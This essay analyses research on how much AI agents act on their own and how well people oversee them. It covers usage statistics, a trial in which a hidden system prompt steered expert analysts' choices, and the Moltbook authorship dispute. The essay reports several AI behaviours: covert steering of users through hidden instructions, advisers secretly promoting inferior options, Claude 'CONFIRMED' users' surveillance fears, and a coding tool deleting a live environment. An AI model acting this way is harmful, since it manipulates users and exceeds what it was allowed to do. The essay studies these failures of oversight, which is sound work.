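Run time is a poor measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A model can finish the same job sooner because it is faster or because it splits the work among several copies of itself. An AI agent may also delete a database in a second, or spend forty minutes running slow tests without making any important decision.

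### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn this off, and those with fewer than 50 sessions do so completely in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

These two trends are compatible because people can oversee an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its actions. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug in a shop's checkout page. If she approves every command, she has little reason to interrupt, because nothing happens without her consent. If she lets the commands run and watches the list of changed files, she may notice that the agent is rewriting the wrong part of the program, stop it and tell it where to look. She has then directed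 the work without approving any commands, possibly better than someone who judged thirty commands one at a time without considering their overall direction.

Interrupting an agent, unlike approving its actions, happens after an action has started. This works for an edit that the programmer can undo, but not for an email that has already reached a customer. Interrupting also requires somebody to be watching.

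Anthropic reads its figures as a sign of "some form of active monitoring" by experienced users. The figures are consistent with that reading but don't establish it. Both curves are averages over people with similar experience, and both could rise even if the people who switch off approval are not the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The users with the most sessions are also unusual, because the approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day.

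People interrupt for some reasons other than correcting the agent. Claude grouped the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the largest group, at 32%, was supplying missing technical context or correcting something. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the developer influences when users get to direct the work, and Claude determines which options they choose from. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

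People give AI agents some direction before the agents act, which measures of approvals and interruptions don't capture. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of software developers, describes people planning the work with the agent, listing forbidden commands, and monitoring the agent in real time.

Usage records also don't show whether oversight works. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which programmers worked with an AI agent on tasks with and without planted defects. It distinguishes perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with the defect). An interruption rate measures behaviour, so it doesn't show how many defects people missed while watching.

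### A million actions on the API

Anthropic had Claude label 998,481 tool calls from its API. About 80% came from AI agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible.

The 73% could be too high or too low. When Anthropic's researchers checked the labels by hand, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled an action as having no person involved, but that it sometimes labeled a person as involved when none was. For example, an AI agent that moderates an online forum handles text that people wrote, though none of them is directing it. These errors make the figure too high. It could be too low because companies may have staff who review an agent's work before it takes effect, and Anthropic can't see that review through the API.

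The figure is also a share of actions rather than of AI agents, so a coding job with two hundred file edits counts two hundred times as much as a job with one payment. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and programmers can test and reverse most of what an agent does. The proportions could be quite different in a sample of law firms.

People were less involved in harder tasks. They were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic offers two likely explanations: approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give Claude more independence.

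Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Sending meeting reminders got 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records got 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups of actions scored high on both, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest were security tests rather than real events.

### Who decides what to do, and who decides how

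Counting stops and approvals doesn't show what people decided. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in each session and attributes each one to Claude or the user. The paper separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

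That roughly fits the common picture in which people set goals and AI agents choose the means, but Claude still made about three in ten planning decisions, which include deciding when a job is finished. The percentages also weight all decisions equally, so choosing to rebuild a payment system could count the same as choosing the colour of a button.

A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per instruction. It took about eight when the user kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning. Instructions from people the classifier rated as experts in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never programmed in Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce. Such a person can hand over more work because the instruction already specifies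 more of what to do. A long unsupervised run may therefore result from close direction at the start.

All these sessions were interactive, with a person present to give instructions. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity. People probably play a smaller part in the decisions there.

### Automation and augmentation

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers ordinary conversations as well as coding. It classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input. Automation can be "directive", as in "translate this document", or a feedback loop, as when a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Augmentation covers conversations in which the user learns something, works on a task with Claude over several rounds, or gets feedback. The two categories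 can be hard to separate, since the classifier could label a conversation in which someone asks for three changes to an email as either a feedback loop or joint work.

In September 2025, the *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39%, and suggested that users were entrusting Claude with more. The next edition found a shift back towards collaboration. In its November 2025 sample, 52% of conversations were augmentation and 45% were automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. The 39% and 45% figures don't show a rise, because directive conversations are only one part of automation.

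Other changes make the series even harder to interpret. Earlier editions sampled seven-day periods, whereas the edition based on spring 2026 data uses continuous sampling and groups chat with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic notes in that edition that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. If people who want to hand over whole tasks move from chat to Claude Code, the automated share of chat can fall while overall delegation grows. Claude also classifies the conversations, as Anthropic (2026) explains in the January edition, so a new version of the model might label the same conversation differently.

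The contrast between chat and programmatic use is more stable. Anthropic found in January 2026 that automated use was still dominant on the API, where a company's software sends the requests. But a high automated share there mostly reflects the absence of conversation, and people could be directing the work closely or loosely. For example, a program might send Claude ten thousand customer complaints to sort without any back-and-forth, using categories and instructions that somebody wrote beforehand.

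The spring 2026 edition uses a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how much Claude decides. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. Producing a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, compared with a single human prompt in Claude Code. The gap in scores was still 0.26 points when both groups used the same model family, Sonnet. That supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is partly a design decision, although people who already mean to delegate may be more likely to choose Claude Code.

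### Evidence from other organisations

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. It covers how different firms build AI agents, which usage records from one company can't show. The paper focuses on 86 systems that were in production or pilot use. In 68% of these, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. More than 90% served human users rather than other software.

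The interviews help to explain why. Reliability was the builders' main difficulty, and they deliberately gave up some capability to keep systems controllable. Many released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and staff could catch them. Although the builders closely limited agents' steps, people did not always watch the agents work. Fifteen of the 20 systems could run in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches.

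The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey also predates the much stronger models of 2026.

Evidence from the second half of 2026 comes mainly from AI companies' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but a large minority needed no intervention. OpenAI adds that people set the research priorities and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. However, OpenAI measured output by volume of text, which can understate the agents' role in planning because a decision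 to abandon a project can take one sentence.

The share of code that AI writes is a bad guide to who directs the work, because an engineer can direct a change without typing any of it. At Google, for example, AI was generating 75% of new code by April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some parts of AI research were being automated but that humans remained involved.

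People also do much of their work after the AI agent has finished, and the agent's own records don't cover it. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents greatly increased the code that developers produced but not the software that firms shipped. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French account of what appears to be the same study, reports that review times rose 49% and requests for review nearly doubled. These figures don't show how much reviewers really decide when they approve such code.

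### What AI agents can do alone and what people let them do alone

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It compares an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours with its own finding that Claude Code turns at the 99.9th percentile lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need and Anthropic's measures how long Claude ran, and a model might do five hours of human work in twenty minutes.

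Another problem with the comparison is that METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate, in tests where failure has no consequences. Few managers would leave an employee unsupervised on a job that the employee gets wrong half the time. If users stop an AI agent because it would otherwise fail, they are responding to a limit on what it can do, rather than leaving capability unused.

Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is what one would expect if people gave Claude Code more autonomy as it became more capable, so it gives little support to the claim that the autonomy people allow lags behind what the agent can do.

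Differences between groups of users are better evidence. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared use of OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the two tools' combined output for OpenAI's workers, 63.3% for users at other organisations and 16.5% for individuals. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined use, the pattern would be similar wherever the same model was available. They point instead to access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for review. OpenAI's staff aren't typical, because they have no usage limits and work close to the people who build the system. The figures also measure how much work people give to Codex, not how freely they let it act.

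People can also give an agent more permission than its capabilities justify. Engineers at Amazon gave a coding tool an operator's access without requiring a second review, and the tool reportedly deleted a live environment. Bradshaw and colleagues call this over-trust. A firm can over-trust one agent and under-rely on another, for example by making staff approve every harmless edit while an agent elsewhere has a password it shouldn't have.

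People may keep the right to intervene but lose the practical ability to do so because they have more AI agents to watch. More than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 days of agent work to one day of human work, a researcher who only supervised would have less than twenty minutes for each hour of agent work.

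## When a person approves an AI's work, who made the decision?

In the records of Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions. But a record of who made a decision doesn't show who came up with the idea. If an AI agent recommends a statistical method and the analyst answers "yes, do that", a classifier may credit the decision to her, even though she might have said the same if the agent had recommended a different method.

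### A trial with a hidden coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about expert work, which is that the AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reported a randomised trial of that assumption with practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what effect something had. The researchers recruited 61 practitioners, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Fifty used Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without AI. All 50 had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds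 that just under a third had at most two years' experience as analysts, and that they knew the methods but were new to the subject matter.

Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that ran a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board had to decide whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) gives the board's threshold as a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. The board hadn't said how to measure productivity, and this was one of four choices participants had to make before they could recommend anything. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options.

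| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled farms changed over time with how other farms changed | Compare enrolled farms with other farms directly, adjusting for known differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production |

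Both options in each row are defensible, and the data alone can't determine which to use. A board that cares most about small farmers might count every farm equally, while one that cares about total output might not. Yet each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the threshold.

For each participant, a coin flip decided which option Claude would favour in each choice, and another decided whether it would favour rolling the service out or discontinuing it. The researchers put these positions in a hidden system prompt, along with instructions to stay honest, falsify nothing, and change position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants didn't know that the researchers had assigned Claude positions, and Cornelißen reports that none suspected it.

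In the four analytical choices, participants went with Claude's lean 86% of the time. If the lean had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. Some of the agreement is coincidence, because a person who would have chosen yield per hectare anyway had an even chance of getting a Claude that leaned that way. Herdağdelen and colleagues' main estimate removes this coincidence by comparing people whose Claude leaned in opposite directions. The lean changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. If nobody picked an option just to contradict Claude, the randomly assigned lean determined about seven in ten choices, and participants would have made the other three the same way regardless.

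According to Cornelißen, Claude stated its side before the participant took one in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many participants probably had no opinion for Claude to change. But when they did have one and Claude disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when Claude agreed with them. A coin flip had determined which option Claude argued for, so they can't have been responding to anything it knew about which option suited the cooperative better.

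Claude's lean had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the lean did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The estimate is imprecise because each participant made only one recommendation. The lean may also have led some people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but the evidence for that is even weaker (23 points, p = 0.110).

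Claude's leans on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirming, but the result is plausible given how close the estimates could come to the threshold. Whoever picks the measure and the method may be able to influence the conclusion without saying anything about it.

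Cornelißen reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan beforehand prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the most striking result. The delay matters little for an effect of 72 points, which almost any reasonable analysis would find, but it would matter more if the trial's conclusion depended on the borderline results.

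### What participants said about their choices

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than Claude's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated Claude's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned Claude in any answer.

新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind calling this classic subliminal manipulation. That is too strong, because Claude made its arguments openly and the participants remembered what they had chosen. The 15% is also weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks, because people who have to justify a statistical method normally explain its merits and may not think to say who suggested it. Turner concludes only that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That is a problem for journals and employers that rely on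 people's own accounts.

The trial doesn't show that AI agents have a special power over people, either. Cornelißen compares the result to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal they encounter, which psychologists described in 1974. A confident colleague who spoke first might have had the same effect. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group of participants with human advisers who had the same randomly assigned leans.

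### Who chose the lean?

Formally, the participants made every decision, since they could have overruled Claude at any point and they submitted the reports. But for most of the choices, a different coin flip would have produced a different answer. So although the analysis needed their approval to go ahead, that approval usually didn't determine which analysis they ran.

Control over the choice passed from the person using the AI agent to the people who had configured it, not to Claude. The researchers created the leans, assigned them at random and wrote the instructions, and Claude supplied the arguments. Any deployer who writes a system prompt is in the same position as the researchers. Suppose a company sells advice to farmers and also gives cooperatives a free AI agent for evaluating that advice. It could tell the agent to favour whichever measure of productivity makes the advice look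 best. The company would then have made the choice that decided the result, even though the agent's statements were all true and an independent analyst signed the report.

In the trial, both options were defensible, so participants lost little by following Claude. Other evidence suggests that hidden instructions also sway people when one option is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its 233 participants rated their options in everyday decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. These advisers raised the odds of preferring that option roughly five- to eightfold,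 and most participants still called them helpful.

In both experiments, someone could in principle find the instruction and ask who wrote it, but a lean that comes from training is harder to trace. Herdağdelen and colleagues also ran the agent without assigning it a lean, and Cornelißen reports that it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five two-way choices allow 32 combinations, so this is a strong preference. Presumably nobody at Anthropic decided how the agent should measure farm productivity, and the preference is a by-product of the developer's choices in training. Users who follow such a lean still lose the decision, even though nobody took it from them on purpose.

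A lean that nobody chose can also have larger effects than a planted one. The trial's coin flips pushed participants in different directions, so a board that commissioned fifty reports would have noticed the disagreement. If fifty teams use the same model with its default lean, most of their reports may agree, and the board could mistake this for fifty independent confirmations. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in research on AI safety. In introducing a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic also raises the possibility that AI's "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding" of society.

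The 86% figure doesn't apply to default leans, because the researchers had told Claude to argue for one side. A model that prefers a method may still set out the alternatives fairly if nobody has told it not to. The 91% measures what the agent picks when left alone, not how hard it presses a user to agree. Its preference might also be a sensible convention that most statisticians share. Developers could investigate by running the same task many times, comparing the model's choices with those of experts working without AI, and testing how often users follow the default.

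### Deference in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether ordinary use of AI assistants leads people away from their own judgement. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentic to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs first when she doesn't really believe in doing so. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but let the assistant write a public comment that misstates her position because she is short of time.

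A transcript seldom shows a person's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

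Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users who believed they were victims of organised surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. If moderate cases are included, the rates rise to about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% in those about health, but stay below 1% in software development.

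Sharma and colleagues found signs that the harm had actually occurred even less often, with distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. For example, some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, writing things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But the classifier may have overcounted the rarest categories, because even a few false positives can considerably inflate rates this low. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

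The low rate for software development doesn't show that people make the decisions there. The study looked for false beliefs and for value-laden choices that people had handed over to the AI, and it screened out most technical work. Under its definition, many participants in the farming trial would not count as disempowered, since Claude told them nothing false and they may have had no values at stake in choosing a statistical method. The choice of weighting is a less clear case, because it determines how much small farms matter. An analyst who accepts Claude's weighting as a technical detail may have let Claude settle a question of fairness that she would have answered differently.

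Among conversations that users rated, those that worried the researchers (the ones with moderate or severe potential) received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues see a possible conflict between users' short-term preferences and long-term interests, but acknowledge that the ratings could also reflect a robust desire to defer.

### How reviewing changes the reviewer

A person who delegates a decision can still check the result, and companies often present this "human in the loop" as their answer to the risks of AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the arrangement wears out the people it depends on.

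Part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument is that an AI agent produces plans, tool calls, intermediate results and explanations faster than a person can read them. The user has to follow all this while pursuing her own goal, and after many requests for permission she may stop paying attention to what she is approving. People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

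The other part concerns skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same with AI agents. A programmer who has spent two years approving code may have become worse at judging it, and a beginner may never learn to judge it.

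They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approval as a training signal, and a tired reviewer approves whatever is easy to approve. Training on those approvals could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review even less likely. This could happen without any developer intending it.

This is a position paper, and its evidence comes largely from older kinds of automation, other generative AI tools, and users' own reports of boredom and inattention. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose, or how quickly, when they supervise AI agents. The farming trial can't show this either, because participants worked for only about an hour.

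Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an AI agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. Their reply works for an agent editing files during a long job, but less well for the trial, in which Claude offered recommendations that the participants had every opportunity to evaluate.

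Expertise seems to help only in some cases. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a study in which 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task into parts and examine the agent's output. In the farming trial, by contrast, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced Claude's influence, according to IT之家. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the difference also makes sense. Experts can recognise an invalid solution, but neither option in the trial was wrong.

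This affects how an organisation should test its reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and seeing whether the reviewer finds them. This measures attention, but a reviewer who caught every planted error could still accept the agent's position on every open question. They also suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, which would show when someone changes her mind and make anchoring less likely. A third proposal is to track whether people overrule the agent less often as they tire or as tasks grow more complex. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to score well on the measure rather than review well.

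### Taking advice and giving up judgement

People follow advice all the time without anyone thinking they have given up control. A patient who takes the drug her doctor recommends has still decided to take it, and would be foolish to insist on working out the dose herself. Sharma and colleagues likewise argue that deference disempowers people only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions against their values.

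The farming trial gives this reply some support. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with Claude, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The comparison isn't a fair test of what Claude added, because the group without AI had only 11 people, all of whom had chosen to be in it. Participants who found Claude's code reliable still had some reason to trust its recommendations, but being good at running an analysis doesn't make an adviser right about what the board should value.

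People can also defer too little to AI. In an earlier experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. Telling these radiologists to rely more on their own judgement would have made the problem worse.

In his essay *The Death of Judgment?*, the law professor Thomas A. Smith considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgment. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), Smith accepts that deferring to the machine is often rational, but argues that doing so throughout a career may erode the abilities that human control depends on.

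High agreement with an AI agent could mean either that people are taking good advice or that they have stopped judging it. To tell the two apart, researchers could vary the quality of the advice. People who use their judgement should follow good recommendations more often than bad ones, and should be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. If they accept good and bad recommendations at the same rate, their approval isn't screening out bad advice. On questions with no right answer, researchers could instead vary the client's priorities. An analyst using their own judgement would choose different weightings for a cooperative that wanted to protect small farms and one that wanted to increase total output, whatever the AI agent recommended.

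Another sign is whether people know what they have delegated. The patient knows that she took the drug on her doctor's advice, and she can get a second opinion. An analyst who doesn't realise there was a choice of measure won't ask for one. Researchers could ask the analyst to make the best case for the option she rejected and say what would have changed her mind. She could probably answer if she had weighed the agent's advice, but if she had merely repeated it, she might be able to give only the agent's argument.

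Testing Smith's concern would take longer. An employer could have some staff do part of their work without AI for a year, then compare how well they and their colleagues judge new cases unaided. Organisations could also change when they ask people to justify their decisions. Smith points out that institutions often demand a justification only from people who depart from a recommendation, which makes agreeing easier even for someone who has doubts.

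## When AI agents seemed to act on their own, were people behind it?

In the farming trial, a hidden instruction largely determined the main choices in reports that human analysts signed. The reverse also happens, when an AI agent appears to have written a post or discovered something new and people later turn out to have played a larger part than readers assumed. Two such disputes in 2026 concerned a social network for AI agents and a discovery in biology.

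### Moltbook and its owners

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. People could read it, but only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days the agents were promoting cryptocurrencies and debating whether they were conscious. Some founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, others wrote manifestos against humanity, and a few seemed to be inventing a private language. Screenshots spread widely. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

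The security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 each. A person could register any number of agents with a simple loop, or post as an "agent" by sending the site an ordinary web request. Moltbook could not check whether an AI model had written the text. Wiz concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots".

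That conclusion fits the registrations better than the posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) counted 55,932 accounts that posted or commented in the first two weeks, so the great majority of the 1.5 million wrote nothing in that time. An earlier version of the paper found 18,651 owners for 22,020 active agents, which suggests that most owners had only one active agent. The number of owners also doesn't show who wrote the posts, because someone with a single agent might dictate every word, while someone with a hundred might never read what the agents write.

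### Using timing to detect human prompting

Li tried to separate posts that people had prompted from posts that agents had made by themselves. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that wakes each agent on a schedule known as a heartbeat. Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits. When an agent wakes, it reads the forum, posts or comments depending on its model's output, and goes dormant until the next heartbeat. If nobody interferes, its posts should be fairly evenly spaced, but a person can disrupt that pattern by telling the agent to post at any moment.

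Li measured how evenly an agent's posts were spaced using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Suppose an agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart. The mean gap is 4 hours, and the squared differences from it are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. The standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71 hours, so the coefficient is 0.71 ÷ 4, or about 0.18. Suppose another agent's posts are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours apart. The mean is again 4 hours, but the squared differences are 9, 9, 9 and 81, which average 27. The standard deviation is about 5.2 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.3.

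Li counted an account as autonomous if its coefficient was below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it was above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and 29.9% were unclear. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify.

Li then searched for the first post containing keywords from each of six viral stories and looked up the timing of the account that wrote it. Li also compared how common each topic was before and after a shutdown in early February.

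| Story | Timing of the first account | Fall in the topic's share of posts after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Human-seeded |
| Manifestos against humanity | Unclear (0.88) | 7.22-fold | Human-seeded |
| Posts about "my human" | Not classified | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
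| Secret language | Not classified | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

None of the six came from an account with regular timing, and Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

The shutdown was also Li's main test of the timing method. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's count, and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that irregular accounts were the ones people were operating.

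### Problems with the timing evidence

The paper gives two figures for the overall share of irregular accounts, 36.9% and 54.8%. The lower figure comes from Li's first version, dated 7 February 2026, in which 2,877 of 7,807 accounts were irregular. Five days later Li published a second version, which added four more days of data, left comments out of the timing calculation and required five posts per account instead of three. These changes raised the irregular share to 54.8%, but the passages on the shutdown still use the old figure. The 87.7% figure also appears in the first version, so it isn't directly comparable with 54.8%. Li would have to recalculate both figures by the same rules to show how unusual the first accounts to return after the shutdown were.

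The revision also removed other support for the method. In the first version, accounts with irregular timing more often belonged to owners with no Twitter followers (28.5%, against 18.3% for the most regular accounts) and scored higher for promotional and similar content. Li argued that timing would have no systematic relationship with content or ownership if it reflected only random variation. The second version found no such relationship, and Li now reads this as a sign that timing and content reflect different aspects of human involvement. That may be right, but by the first version's reasoning, we would also expect this result if irregular timing had little to do with human involvement.

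This leaves the shutdown as the main evidence, and it shows which owners were paying attention more than who wrote the posts. A person had to log each agent in again. An owner who noticed the restart within six hours was evidently following events, but could have reconnected the agent and then let it post whatever its model produced. Likewise, an owner who came back three days later could have dictated every post.

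The shutdown may also have made accounts look irregular. For example, an agent might leave exactly four hours between posts twenty times, then have one 44-hour gap because the site is down. Its coefficient would be about 1.4, and Li would count it as human-influenced even if nobody had ever prompted it. The procedure Li describes drops only gaps shorter than one second, so it would keep the 44-hour gap. The first accounts to return had probably posted before the shutdown, so they would have a long gap like this one, which may have inflated the 54.8% too.

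The second version is inconsistent about which agents returned first after the restart. In one passage it was the human-operated agents, but in another, scheduled agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did, so that 47.9% of active accounts between 3 and 6 February had regular timing. The shutdown is stated to have run from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. A 44-hour shutdown would fit if the site went down on 1 February, a date the paper also gives. But Li counts 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline whichever date is right. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, with extensive help from AI tools including Claude Code, and warns that errors may remain.

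The evidence about the viral stories is weaker than it looks in the table. Li could classify the first account for only four of the six. If those four had been picked at random from all the classified accounts, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847 to the fourth power) that none was regular, so the absence of a regular account is not surprising. A fall in a topic's popularity doesn't identify human effort either. Posts about "my human" had the second-largest fall, which Li attributes to a disruption to the platform's automated suggestions. Li classified the manifestos as "mixed" in the first version, and as human-seeded only after adding a rule that counted any topic as human-seeded if its share had more than halved, unless the platform had suggested it.

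### Regular timing and human direction

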